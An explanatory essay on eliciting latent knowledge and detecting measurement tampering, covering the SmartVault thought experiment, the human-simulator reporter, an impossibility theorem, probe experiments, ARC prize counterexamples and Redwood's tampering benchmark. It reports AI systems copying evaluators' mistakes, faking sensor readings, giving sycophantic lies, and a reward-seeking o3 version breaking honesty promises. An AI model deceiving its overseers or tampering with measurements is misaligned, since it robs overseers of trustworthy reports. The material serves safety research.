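To find which sequences had received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing pieces of words, up to 30 times per sequence. The model gave the garbled versions too much probability. A model with this fault underestimates how much more likely a strange but sensible sentence is than nonsense. The artificial language came from the same kind of model as those being tested, which should have made it easier to learn than English, though the two languages may differ in other ways.

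Later work suggests that such errors decrease only slowly as datasets grow. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains this with a simplified model of text in which a few items are very common and a great many are rare. As the dataset grows, the old rare items appear more often, but it also gains new items that appear only once, which are the ones the Good-Turing estimate counts.

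*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained on graphs (sets of points joined by links) written out as sequences. The missing mass was 13% to 22% among the rarest patterns and below 1% among the others. In every dataset, the models never produced some of the rare patterns. Such errors also affect estimates of how often a model will produce a rare output, because the model's own probabilities may be least accurate for such outputs.

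### Drift towards a constant

The FourCastNet version trained without strong storms predicted intensities for extreme cyclones that were too close to those it had seen. Many networks show a related tendency when their inputs become very unfamiliar. For *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs that were less and less like the training data. The outputs often drifted towards a constant, close to the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a model that classifies images, that output is the share of each class in the training data.

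Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. An unfamiliar input produces signals that match the learned weights poorly, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input.

Whether this default is safe depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, a model could assign an image to one of ten classes or abstain. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. If the model learns to predict the points for each choice, its constant answer for any class is

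0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining has an expected value of 0, so the model abstains more often as the images become stranger. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstains, because "abstain" is never the right label in its training data.

The owner of the SmartVault could try the same approach. Suppose a model predicts the points for two actions, reporting that the diamond is safe and calling a guard, and the diamond is gone in 1% of the training cases. A correct "safe" report earns 1 point, and calling the guard earns 0. If a wrong "safe" report loses 50 points, the average for reporting "safe" is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the default is to report "safe". If it loses 1,000 points, the average is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the default is to call the guard. The default changes when the penalty exceeds 99 points.

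This helps only if the model drifts in the case that matters. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small separate model could tell the new inputs from the training data. A convincing false picture of the diamond may look just like the training pictures, in which case nothing would cause a model that receives only the screen image to drift. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a network fail. A sequence of actions that a search selected for its score may resemble adversarial inputs more than random noise.

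Other networks do not settle on a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, for some training sets, the outputs of very wide networks of a standard type become extremely large far from the data. Adding a single step that rescales the internal signals prevents this. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), 100 small networks that differed only in their random starting point disagreed more with one another outside the training data than within it. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning, but not a dependable one, because all five training runs of FourCastNet without strong storms failed in the same direction.

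*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that drifting to a plausible constant is in some respects more dangerous than producing a wild output, because it looks less suspicious. If the vault's model gave a 4,000% chance that the diamond was safe, the owner would go and look. An output of 99%, which is the share of safe nights in the training data, would probably reassure them.

### What withholding cases can show about the vault

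The weather experiments give the owner a reason to consider the kind of tampering examples in the data as well as their number. FourCastNet learned little about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones, but a good deal from strong cyclones in another ocean. By analogy, a few examples of skilful tampering in another building might help more than thousands of clumsy attempts in the owner's own vault. This is a hypothesis, and the cyclone result may carry over poorly, because cyclones in both oceans obey the same physics while a thief can change tricks.

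The owner could test the model by withholding the most skilful examples of tampering from training and using them as the test set. ERA5 already contains the correct answers for storms, but someone has to stage the tampering cases and record what really happened, which is how measurement tampering datasets are made.

If the model fails, the owner knows this gap in the data matters for this model. If it passes, the remaining data may have contained a close substitute, as GraphCast's did for the Dubai storm. The owner should then find and remove any likely substitutes too, and retrain and retest the model. Even if the model passes this stricter test, the result covers only tricks that somebody was able to stage, and the owner would still have to extrapolate to tricks that nobody has thought of.

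## Why correct training answers do not settle the tampering case

The reporter is the model that answers questions from the predictor's internal state. Suppose an owner has no tampering cases to withhold from training and knows only that the reporter has answered every checkable question correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would both have this record.

### Two reporters

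To make the difference concrete, they imagine that the predictor and the owner each understand the world through a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The owner's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, giving what is there.

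The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. To say where the diamond is, it finds the diamond among the points and checks which of the owner's categories that point belongs to. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including its predicted part, from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

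| Situation | What happens | What the screen shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Visible tampering | A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A crooked photograph | No | No |
| Perfect tampering | A thief takes the diamond and the camera keeps showing it | The diamond | No | Yes |

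The last row assumes that the predictor has correctly inferred what happened. If the tampering leads the predictor to a wrong inference too, the direct translator will also answer yes, because it reports what the predictor has inferred.

The training examples all come from the first three rows. Let D mean that training produced a direct translator and H that it produced a human simulator. Bayes' rule shows how the odds between them change once the owner has seen the reporter's answers:

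P(D | answers) / P(H | answers) = P(D) / P(H) × P(answers | D) / P(answers | H)

The direct translator and the human simulator are both certain to answer every training question correctly, so even a million correct answers give a likelihood ratio of 1. An owner who thought the direct translator three times as likely as the human simulator before seeing those answers should still think so afterward. One case of perfect tampering in which the owner knew the truth would be far more informative. If the human simulator had a 1% chance of answering that case correctly and the direct translator were certain to, a correct answer would raise the odds from 3:1 to 300:1.

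The prior odds, P(D) / P(H), describe how often this training method produces each reporter when both fit the data, so they depend on the method's inductive bias. The choice of training questions can still affect these odds, for instance if some are slow to answer by simulating a person. But the owner can't tell from correct answers which reporter they have.

The tie also depends on perfect labels. If tampering fools the people who label the examples even once, the human simulator reproduces their mistake, while the direct translator's correct answer counts as wrong. Such mistakes push training towards the human simulator.

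### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. The paper describes a training environment with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the world, a decision variable represents the AI's answer, and a utility variable represents the score that training tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the AI can observe that variable before answering.

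The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but it isn't in the report and the developers cannot see it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the answer or the score.

A variable is *latent* for someone who cannot observe it directly, even if they can infer it. Here, sunshine is latent for both the AI and the developers. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge depends on the variable being latent for the people asking the question, because they cannot check the answer against it.

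A distribution shift changes how some of the variables in the diagram behave, as when the reports start coming from a hotter country and the average temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees. Friedl and colleagues define an *agent* as a rule that assigns a way of answering to each such distribution. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if the way of answering it assigns to each one earns the highest possible expected score there. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reports "no wind", but the developers score answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the report and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

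An answer *y* about a variable Y is *honest* if, according to the agent's own model of the world, no other value is more probable:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′

An answer is *truthful* if Y has the value the answer gives. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest decision that is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents in suitable environments, provided that the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train an honest agent, at least on the training distributions.

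The framework assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. The first assumption sets aside the possibility that a predictor's concepts do not match human ones, a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues focus on.

The theorem then adds four conditions. An evaluator, which may be a person or an automated system, scores the agent's answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but it does make mistakes on at least one other distribution. Finally, the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under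 these conditions, training may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would give, instead of an honest agent. The human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

In the weather example, suppose the evaluator judges sunshine from the temperature and rainfall, and is right about every training report. Later the rain gauge jams at zero. An agent that knows about the fault might infer from the temperature and wind that it is probably raining. The honest answer is then that the sun isn't shining, but the evaluator sees a warm day without rain and would say the sun is shining, as would an evaluation simulator.

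The proof compares two scoring rules. One gives a point for answering with the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and the other for matching the evaluator. On the training distributions the evaluator is always right, so the same ways of answering are optimal under both rules. On some other distribution the evaluator is wrong, and an answer that earns a point under one rule earns nothing under the other.

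An agent that is optimal under the second rule on every distribution is also optimal under the first rule on the training distributions, so it counts as robustly capable there. The training method could produce any robustly capable agent, including this one. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer, although its own model of the world supports a different one.

The proof depends mainly on the condition of indifference. Given that condition, it only needs to establish that the evaluation simulator is among the agents with a perfect training score. Real training methods favour some agents over others, but a method is still indifferent under the definition if the developers cannot rule either agent out. A method that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would qualify, as long as nobody could tell in advance which run would fail.

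The theorem therefore excludes a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone. It does not show that a dishonest agent is likely, and a training method might have very good odds of producing an honest one. Nor does it rule out methods that use the agent's internals, because they may be able to distinguish two agents that give identical answers. The title of the paper suggests a broader result than this. Friedl and colleagues themselves recommend research on using models' internals to provide feedback. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* had already suspected that better data would not be enough and that the training loss would need a term for the model's structure. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

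A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score than answering honestly. The theorem also requires that the best way of answering depends on the distribution and that the answer affects nothing except the score. Random mistakes that the agent cannot predict do not necessarily have this effect.

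*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a finite set of tests may not reveal whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, if its behaviour depends on clues that it is being evaluated. This result also assumes that the possible models include some that behave the same way on every test but differently elsewhere.

### Why reading the internal state is not enough

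Any reporter reads the predictor's internal state, including the human simulator, which extracts the predicted video from it. Using that state therefore helps only if it makes training more likely to produce one reporter than the other.

An experiment with *probes* shows the problem. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, in a game where the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn to detect either.

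Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case of 1 above a randomly chosen case of 0. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. On its conversations with rivals, probes trained only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006, so they ranked the cases almost exactly backwards. A probe would do this whether it read the answer the game called for or the model's own answer, because this model always gave rivals the answer the game called for. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true bit could still be read from the model.

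In another test, the tie had a different outcome. Two probes were both perfectly accurate on conversations with allies under the same instructions, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An owner who checked them only on conversations with allies would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, so the separated labels may not explain the whole improvement. The secret bit was also in the prompt, and the successful probes may only have detected a stored copy of it, whereas the vault's input contains no explicit statement that the diamond is gone.

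### Penalising the reporter's complexity and effort

If correct answers cannot separate the two reporters, training might separate them by how they work, for example by adding a penalty to the loss that is larger for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties and looked for a *counterexample* to each, a possible world in which the penalty would favour the human simulator.

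A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the translator only needs a mapping from each human concept to how it appears in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how a person understands the world. But the predictor can keep growing while the model of a person stays a fixed size, so beyond some point simulating a person is simpler than translating. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, for example, even "how many people are in the room?" may require a long and complicated translation.

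A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, whereas the simulator must work out a person's beliefs from the video. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, just looking up the relevant ones may take longer than simulating the person. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive, and they leave open whether a clever set of questions could require so much reasoning from the simulated person that direct translation would be faster.

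Another proposal is to penalise the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, after it has computed where the diamond is, so a reporter that needs the video should receive a larger penalty. This fails if a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering succeeds, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may not yet have stolen it. A reporter that stops once it has determined either what is true or what the owner will believe can therefore answer "safe" early and receive a smaller penalty.

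### The prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that survived all the counterexamples it had listed. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The Center also described a new counterexample for each of the main families of prizewinning proposals.

**Continuity.** Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Putting it up takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt, so by the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. The human simulator's answer is "gone" for the first nine attempts and "safe" for the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose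 answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only slightly.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, and the human simulator might be the smoother of the two. One possible fix is to train the predictor to represent the world more continuously. But small changes in the world can also have abrupt consequences. For example, a slightly faster ball can end up somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

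Of the two reporters, the simulator needs the observations the predictor predicted, while the translator needs the earlier results that led to them. Several entrants proposed limiting the number of activations a reporter may use. Others proposed training another model, a reconstructor, to recover the video from the activations the reporter used, and penalising the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded.

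If the reporter can choose different activations for each question, it will sometimes need fewer to determine what a person would believe than to determine the truth. It can then answer dishonestly in just those cases. Fixing in advance which activations it may use for each question might prevent this. But that fails if the predictor keeps a running list of facts whose positions depend on the order in which it detected them, because the activations an honest reporter needs would then vary from case to case.

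Another repair is to give each of many reporters a different random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every subset large enough for translation will also allow simulation.

Another model could compress the predictor's state into a short summary instead of selecting activations. The summary would have to contain enough information to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. A reporter using this summary could not easily predict what a person watching the screen would believe.

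However, the compressor might do the simulation itself. It could work out which answers a person would consider likely and give those the shortest codes, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. The resulting summary would be very efficient because it would leave out everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning for a person, but it would also repeat the person's mistakes.

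This counterexample also assumes that the compressor can use a computational shortcut, because the simplest version would have to go through every possible world, which is not feasible. The Alignment Research Center expects that the best compressor would in practice translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. That would be an improvement, but the owner would still need to know which it was doing when the camera failed.

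When tampering is perfect, the direct translator's answers carry more information than the human simulator's, because only the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a false picture of one. Simply rewarding varied answers fails, because a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among explanations a person would find plausible. A better test is whether the answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations.

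But the reporter can pass information to the second AI in code, for instance through its choice of words. Entrants responded by allowing only a small set of answers and requiring them to be consistent. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, considered penalizing the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. This discourages the reporter from varying its answers just to send a message, if the coded answers are less predictable than the true ones. They agreed that the penalty does not solve the general problem.

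In the harder counterexample, the reporter could invent answers to questions that no one can check against the vault's video, such as questions about the far side of the Moon, and use those answers as a code for the predictor's state. Twenty invented yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish about a million states. The owner could exclude questions about the Moon, but not every question that can't be checked against the video. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is one of those questions, so a reporter might use its answer as part of the code.

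Some entrants proposed training the predictor gradually, starting with one so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. Developers would then improve the predictor in small steps and penalise large changes to the reporter. An honest reporter might remain honest because each step would require only a small adjustment. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest.

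In the counterexample, a predictor learns a second way of predicting the world. At first it might give the new method only 1% of the weight in its forecasts, so its behaviour hardly changes. The direct translator still needs a complete new translation for that method, and it may be easier to add a human simulator instead. The finished reporter could then be honest when the predictor uses the old method but misleading when it uses the new one.

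**Extrapolating to a better judge.** Developers could also label each training answer with the quality of the judge who gave it, then ask the finished model for the answer of a much better judge than any in the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this idea to language models by training them on several levels of oversight and requesting the ideal level when they are used. The Alignment Research Center objects to such proposals because no judge in the data ever had the requested label. The model may treat the label as a mistake in the records, as a predictor may treat the description of a sensor that nobody installed.

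Training many reporters and keeping those that agree does not avoid these problems, because if training tends to produce human simulators, most of the reporters that agree will be human simulators.

### How likely the counterexamples are

A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect direct translation in practice. The Alignment Research Center abandons a method once it finds any consistent world in which the method fails, however unlikely. It concedes in its contest rules that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The counterexamples often need several conditions to hold together, for example that the predictor's concepts are very hard to translate while a person's beliefs are easy to simulate. A real predictor trained partly on human language might use concepts close to human ones.

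Some experiments support the sceptic. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have reproduced the mistakes.

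The best type of probe mostly tracked the truth, recovering 75% of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The share recovered ranged from 40% on a set of science questions to more than 90% on some other subjects. The models had learned the correct answers from Alice's examples, and Bob's errors followed simple rules. The result is encouraging evidence about small models with a known fault, but it provides little evidence about a predictor that understands a trick no person does.

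*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the other four, but did not detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them. A probe's success on several types of dishonesty is therefore weak evidence that it will detect a type missing from its training data.

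There is also direct evidence that training can favour an agent that aims to satisfy its evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. Serving the developers and satisfying the grader, the automated system that scores the model, produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these two aims apart, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. The documents taught some copies that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught others the reverse.

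They then gave the models a task that required breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore affected its behaviour much more later in training. A reporter trained on careful people's labels may develop differently, but the result makes it hard to assume that training would naturally produce the intended behaviour.

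The sceptic is right that a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible, but nobody has a good estimate of how probable it is. Researchers can measure how often probes and models generalise well where they know the truth, but the vault's owner needs to know how often they do so when people cannot recognise the tampering. Christiano and colleagues work on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. This is a good reason to look for stronger methods, though it doesn't show that the ordinary method will fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

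Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reporter is a human simulator and, independently, a 20% chance that the vault's search will find a way to tamper perfectly and prefer that to guarding the diamond if nothing exposes the tampering. The chance of losing the diamond without warning in this way is 2%. Another million correct answers on ordinary nights would not change the 10%. To change it, the owner needs someone to stage cases in which a human simulator and an honest reporter would give different answers, or needs a way to compare the internal reasons for their answers.

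## Supplying examples of the missing cases

The owner could try to supply cases that distinguish an honest reporter from one that repeats what a person watching the screen would believe. Researchers have proposed adding sensors, asking about imaginary sensors, showing the model clumsy tampering, and searching for inputs on which it fails. Each proposal relies on the model generalising from the new data in a particular way, and the owner may not notice if it generalises differently.

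### Sensors held back from the model

Suppose the owner installs a second set of cameras and microphones. The owner does not train the predictor to forecast their readings, but does show the readings to the people who label the reporter's training examples. The labelers will catch some tampering that the main camera does not reveal, so the training data will include cases in which the main camera shows the diamond but the right answer is "gone". The owner hopes that a reporter trained on these labels will learn to report the truth.

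The Alignment Research Center objects that training may just produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing them. This may take little extra computation if the predictor can infer where the owner put the new sensors, for instance from the owner's past habits. The simulator does not need an exact list of the sensors, because it can predict readings for any that might exist. It would be detectable only if some tampering fooled every sensor and the owner learned the truth in another way.

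*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* uses held-out sensors differently and does without a reporter. Here the predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the search for a plan uses only the main ones. It picks the sequence of actions A that maximises

E[u(main readings after A) | main readings before A]

where E is the expected value under the predictor's forecasts and u is the score. The held-out readings do not appear in this expression, so the search gains nothing by faking them. If faking them costs any effort that could make the main picture more convincing, the search will leave them alone. The owner can then compare the two sets of forecasts, and a mismatch is evidence of tampering.

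A thief, however, may want to fool every sensor, including the held-out ones. The vault's own plan may also fool the held-out sensors by accident. If it puts a screen close to the diamond, all the cameras in the room will show the same false picture. This becomes more likely as the owner adds main cameras, since a counterfeit diamond may then be the easiest way to fool them all. A held-out sensor is most useful if it measures something quite different from the main sensors, such as weight when those are all cameras.

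The check also becomes less informative each time the owner uses it to reject a design. Suppose the owner considers two situations equally likely. In the easy one, 90% of designs guard the diamond, 9% fake only the main sensors and 1% fake everything. In the hard one, the figures are 5%, 85% and 10%. If the first design passes the check, there is a 90% chance that it guards the diamond. If the first design fails and the second passes, the chance is 59%, and after three failures it is 34%, because each failure is evidence that the owner is in the hard situation, where tampering is easier than guarding the diamond. This calculation assumes that the owner starts afresh each time. Adjusting a design to remove the mismatch would make a pass even less informative.

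### Questions about sensors that do not exist

The owner cannot install every useful sensor, but a predictor trained on sensor descriptions could generate readings for imaginary ones, such as the seismograph under the pedestal in the earlier example. A person could look at hundreds of these predicted readings before deciding whether the diamond is safe.

The danger in that example was that the predictor would treat the description as a sign of something odd in the dataset. This can happen because training rewards it for estimating

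P(reading | everything else it knows, and this description is in the dataset)

A predictor might give a probability of one in a billion to there being a seismograph, and one in 10,000 to someone entering a description of a sensor that doesn't exist. A false description is therefore 100,000 times as probable as a real seismograph, so the best forecast is whatever a false entry would contain, perhaps a blank or a made-up number.

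To give the intended answer, the predictor would have to make a forecast for the same room with a seismograph added, which no training example required. Treating the description as true might not help either, because a world that contains a seismograph despite strong evidence against it may be strange in other ways, which would affect the forecast.

The owner could test for this problem by describing an imaginary camera halfway between two real ones, because its picture would be easy to work out. A blank or bizarre forecast would reveal the problem. An accurate forecast would show that the predictor can handle imaginary sensors in ordinary scenes, but it might still fail during tampering.

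Even a perfect forecast of the imaginary seismograph's reading may be useless. If the vault's AI tampers with any sensor it finds, it would have tampered with the seismograph too, so the correct forecast would be of a false reading. The Alignment Research Center also imagines many tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with copies. If someone broke an egg, the machines could produce the sound of cracking and then the yolk.

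Instead of imagining sensors, the owner could ask a second AI to design an experiment that would reveal tampering, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine. But an experiment can also tamper with the vault and create false evidence of tampering. The owner might therefore count only short experiments, assuming that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking the evidence. The Center gives a counterexample in which an AI that tampers for 10N + 100 steps can undo its work in N steps. Tampering for 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, but tampering for 3,100 steps takes 300. If someone can fake evidence of tampering in an untouched vault in 200 steps, the vault with 3,100 steps of tampering will look safer than the untouched one.

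### Premises the model finds nearly impossible

The imaginary seismograph is an example of a more general problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers models that predict data from a source such as a camera or the web. A user can *condition* such a model by giving it a premise and asking what follows. The premise is always an observation, such as "the camera shows a diamond", because the model has no direct access to whether the diamond is there.

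The model then has to infer what could have led to the observation, including past events. If the premise is that someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably in the ground yesterday. The model can use Bayes' rule to weigh the possible explanations, as the owner did with the two reporters.

When a premise is ordinary, the explanation the user has in mind is usually the most likely one. As the premise becomes harder to explain that way, other explanations that were always improbable can become more likely than the user's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players were most likely brilliant people, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers.

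Their main case is a user who wants research far better than anything people have written, so gives the model the title of a paper that solves the whole problem of aligning AI. A text with that title might come from researchers who did solve it, but it might also be a parody, a prompt that someone typed to get a useful answer, or the work of a powerful AI trying to manipulate its readers. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The extra words presumably changed the kind of document the model predicted without adding to its knowledge of alignment. The example is only an illustration, because it has one sample per prompt and the model had further training beyond prediction.

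A premise can also be too improbable to be useful. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to there being an AI that can fake any observation and would fake this one. If it gives a probability of one in a million to the premise being actually true, the observation is 100 times as likely to be fake as real. Adding details to the premise does not help, because such an AI could fake those too. These probabilities are the model's, and the user's may be very different.

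Users can reduce some of these risks. Dates, web addresses and reports from several independent sources make parody less likely, especially if the labels in the training data were always genuine. For premises about the future, Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking the probability the model assigns to a premise before relying on it. This is harder for premises about an alternative present.

A user can also split a large request into smaller ones. If the chance of faking is again one in 10,000, a premise with a one-in-1,000 chance of arising honestly has about a 9% chance of being fake. Combining three such independent premises in one request lowers the chance that they all arose honestly to one in a billion, which makes faking 100,000 times as likely as the honest explanation. Asking about them separately avoids this, but the chance that at least one of the three is fake is still about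 25% if the risks are independent.

In the vault example, the owner might ask the predictor to assume that a trusted inspector reports at midnight that the diamond is glass, and to explain how the theft happened. If the predictor gives perfect tampering a probability of one in a billion and a mistaken inspector one in 10,000, it will mostly describe what happens after a mistaken report. Even an accurate and detailed description of that would teach the owner nothing about how to steal the diamond.

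### Learning from visible tampering

People can stage failed attempts at tampering, such as placing a crooked photograph over the lens, label them, and train a model to recognise similar plans. This could work if successful tampering uses the same steps or the same obscure physics as the failures. A plan that makes the camera show a diamond has to specify the picture somewhere, so a slightly different plan might make the camera show something physically impossible. Anyone would recognise that as tampering, even without understanding how it worked.

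The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a plan for covert tampering that no visible tampering resembles. It uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a long sequence, which changes unpredictably if any part of the sequence changes. The AI first installs a device containing the hash of its next 50,000 actions. If the hash of the actions it actually takes is different, the device cuts the power to the AI's motors. Without the device, changing action 34,279 might have put a strange picture on the screen, but the device stops the AI before any tampering occurs. Every small change to the plan therefore causes a harmless failure instead of visible tampering.

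A real plan could be almost as fragile without any such device. In a chaotic environment, a different action at step 17 may change which actions are possible at step 140. Two plans that follow the same idea may then share almost no individual actions.

The owner can make many slight changes to a plan and see what the predictor forecasts for each version. If some versions produce visible tampering, the original is suspect. If they all simply fail, the owner has learned little, because a plan that would really stop a skilled thief may be just as fragile. Rejecting every plan that resembles visible tampering can make matters worse, because any tampering plans that remain will be those that don't resemble any recognisable tampering.

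### The measurement tampering benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the first systematic test of whether models can learn about complete tampering from partial tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents the test's four datasets, in which several measurements can all be wrong at once.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | How all of them can mislead |
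|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that holds a diamond | The greatest shine, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list includes "Diamond" | The robber leaves a hard rock, and altered functions report the right shine and text |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI that has to earn a sum of money by a deadline | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records and interferes with the call |
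| Text properties | A text and a list of rules for rewriting it under certain conditions | Whether the rewritten text has positive emotions, a prediction and a reference to a film | Other rules add similar features when the condition in question does not hold |
| Function correctness | A program, a description of its purpose and some tests | Whether each test passes | The program passes the tests but is wrong for other inputs |

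The examples come in two sets. In the *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth, as they might if people understood every action. The *untrusted* set contains harder examples, some with tampering, and the detection methods have no access to its true answers. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements wrongly show a diamond in 2,000 of the untrusted programs, and the measurements disagree in another 3,000.

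The most successful method treats these contradictions as known tampering. Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements for all examples. They then train a probe on its internal activations to distinguish the trusted examples from the untrusted examples with contradictory measurements. Finally, they apply the probe to the untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, hoping that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

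Each method's score is its AUROC for ranking real successes above fakes. The tampering probe scored 0.95 on the diamond programs and 0.86 on the stories. On text properties, it also beat the simple baselines but did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, none of the specialised methods beat the simplest baselines. This may be because an ordinary bug can make a program pass some tests and fail others, so contradictory measurements are not a sign of tampering in that dataset.

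Other methods made different assumptions about how the model works. A "dirtiness" probe was trained to separate trusted positive examples from untrusted ones, in case the fakes were the strangest untrusted examples. Another method removed from the activations the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what remained. *Exclusion fine-tuning* trained the model further but withheld the combined result on untrusted examples where every measurement was positive. It scored 0.89 on the diamond programs but did poorly on the stories. Some methods that used only the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes.

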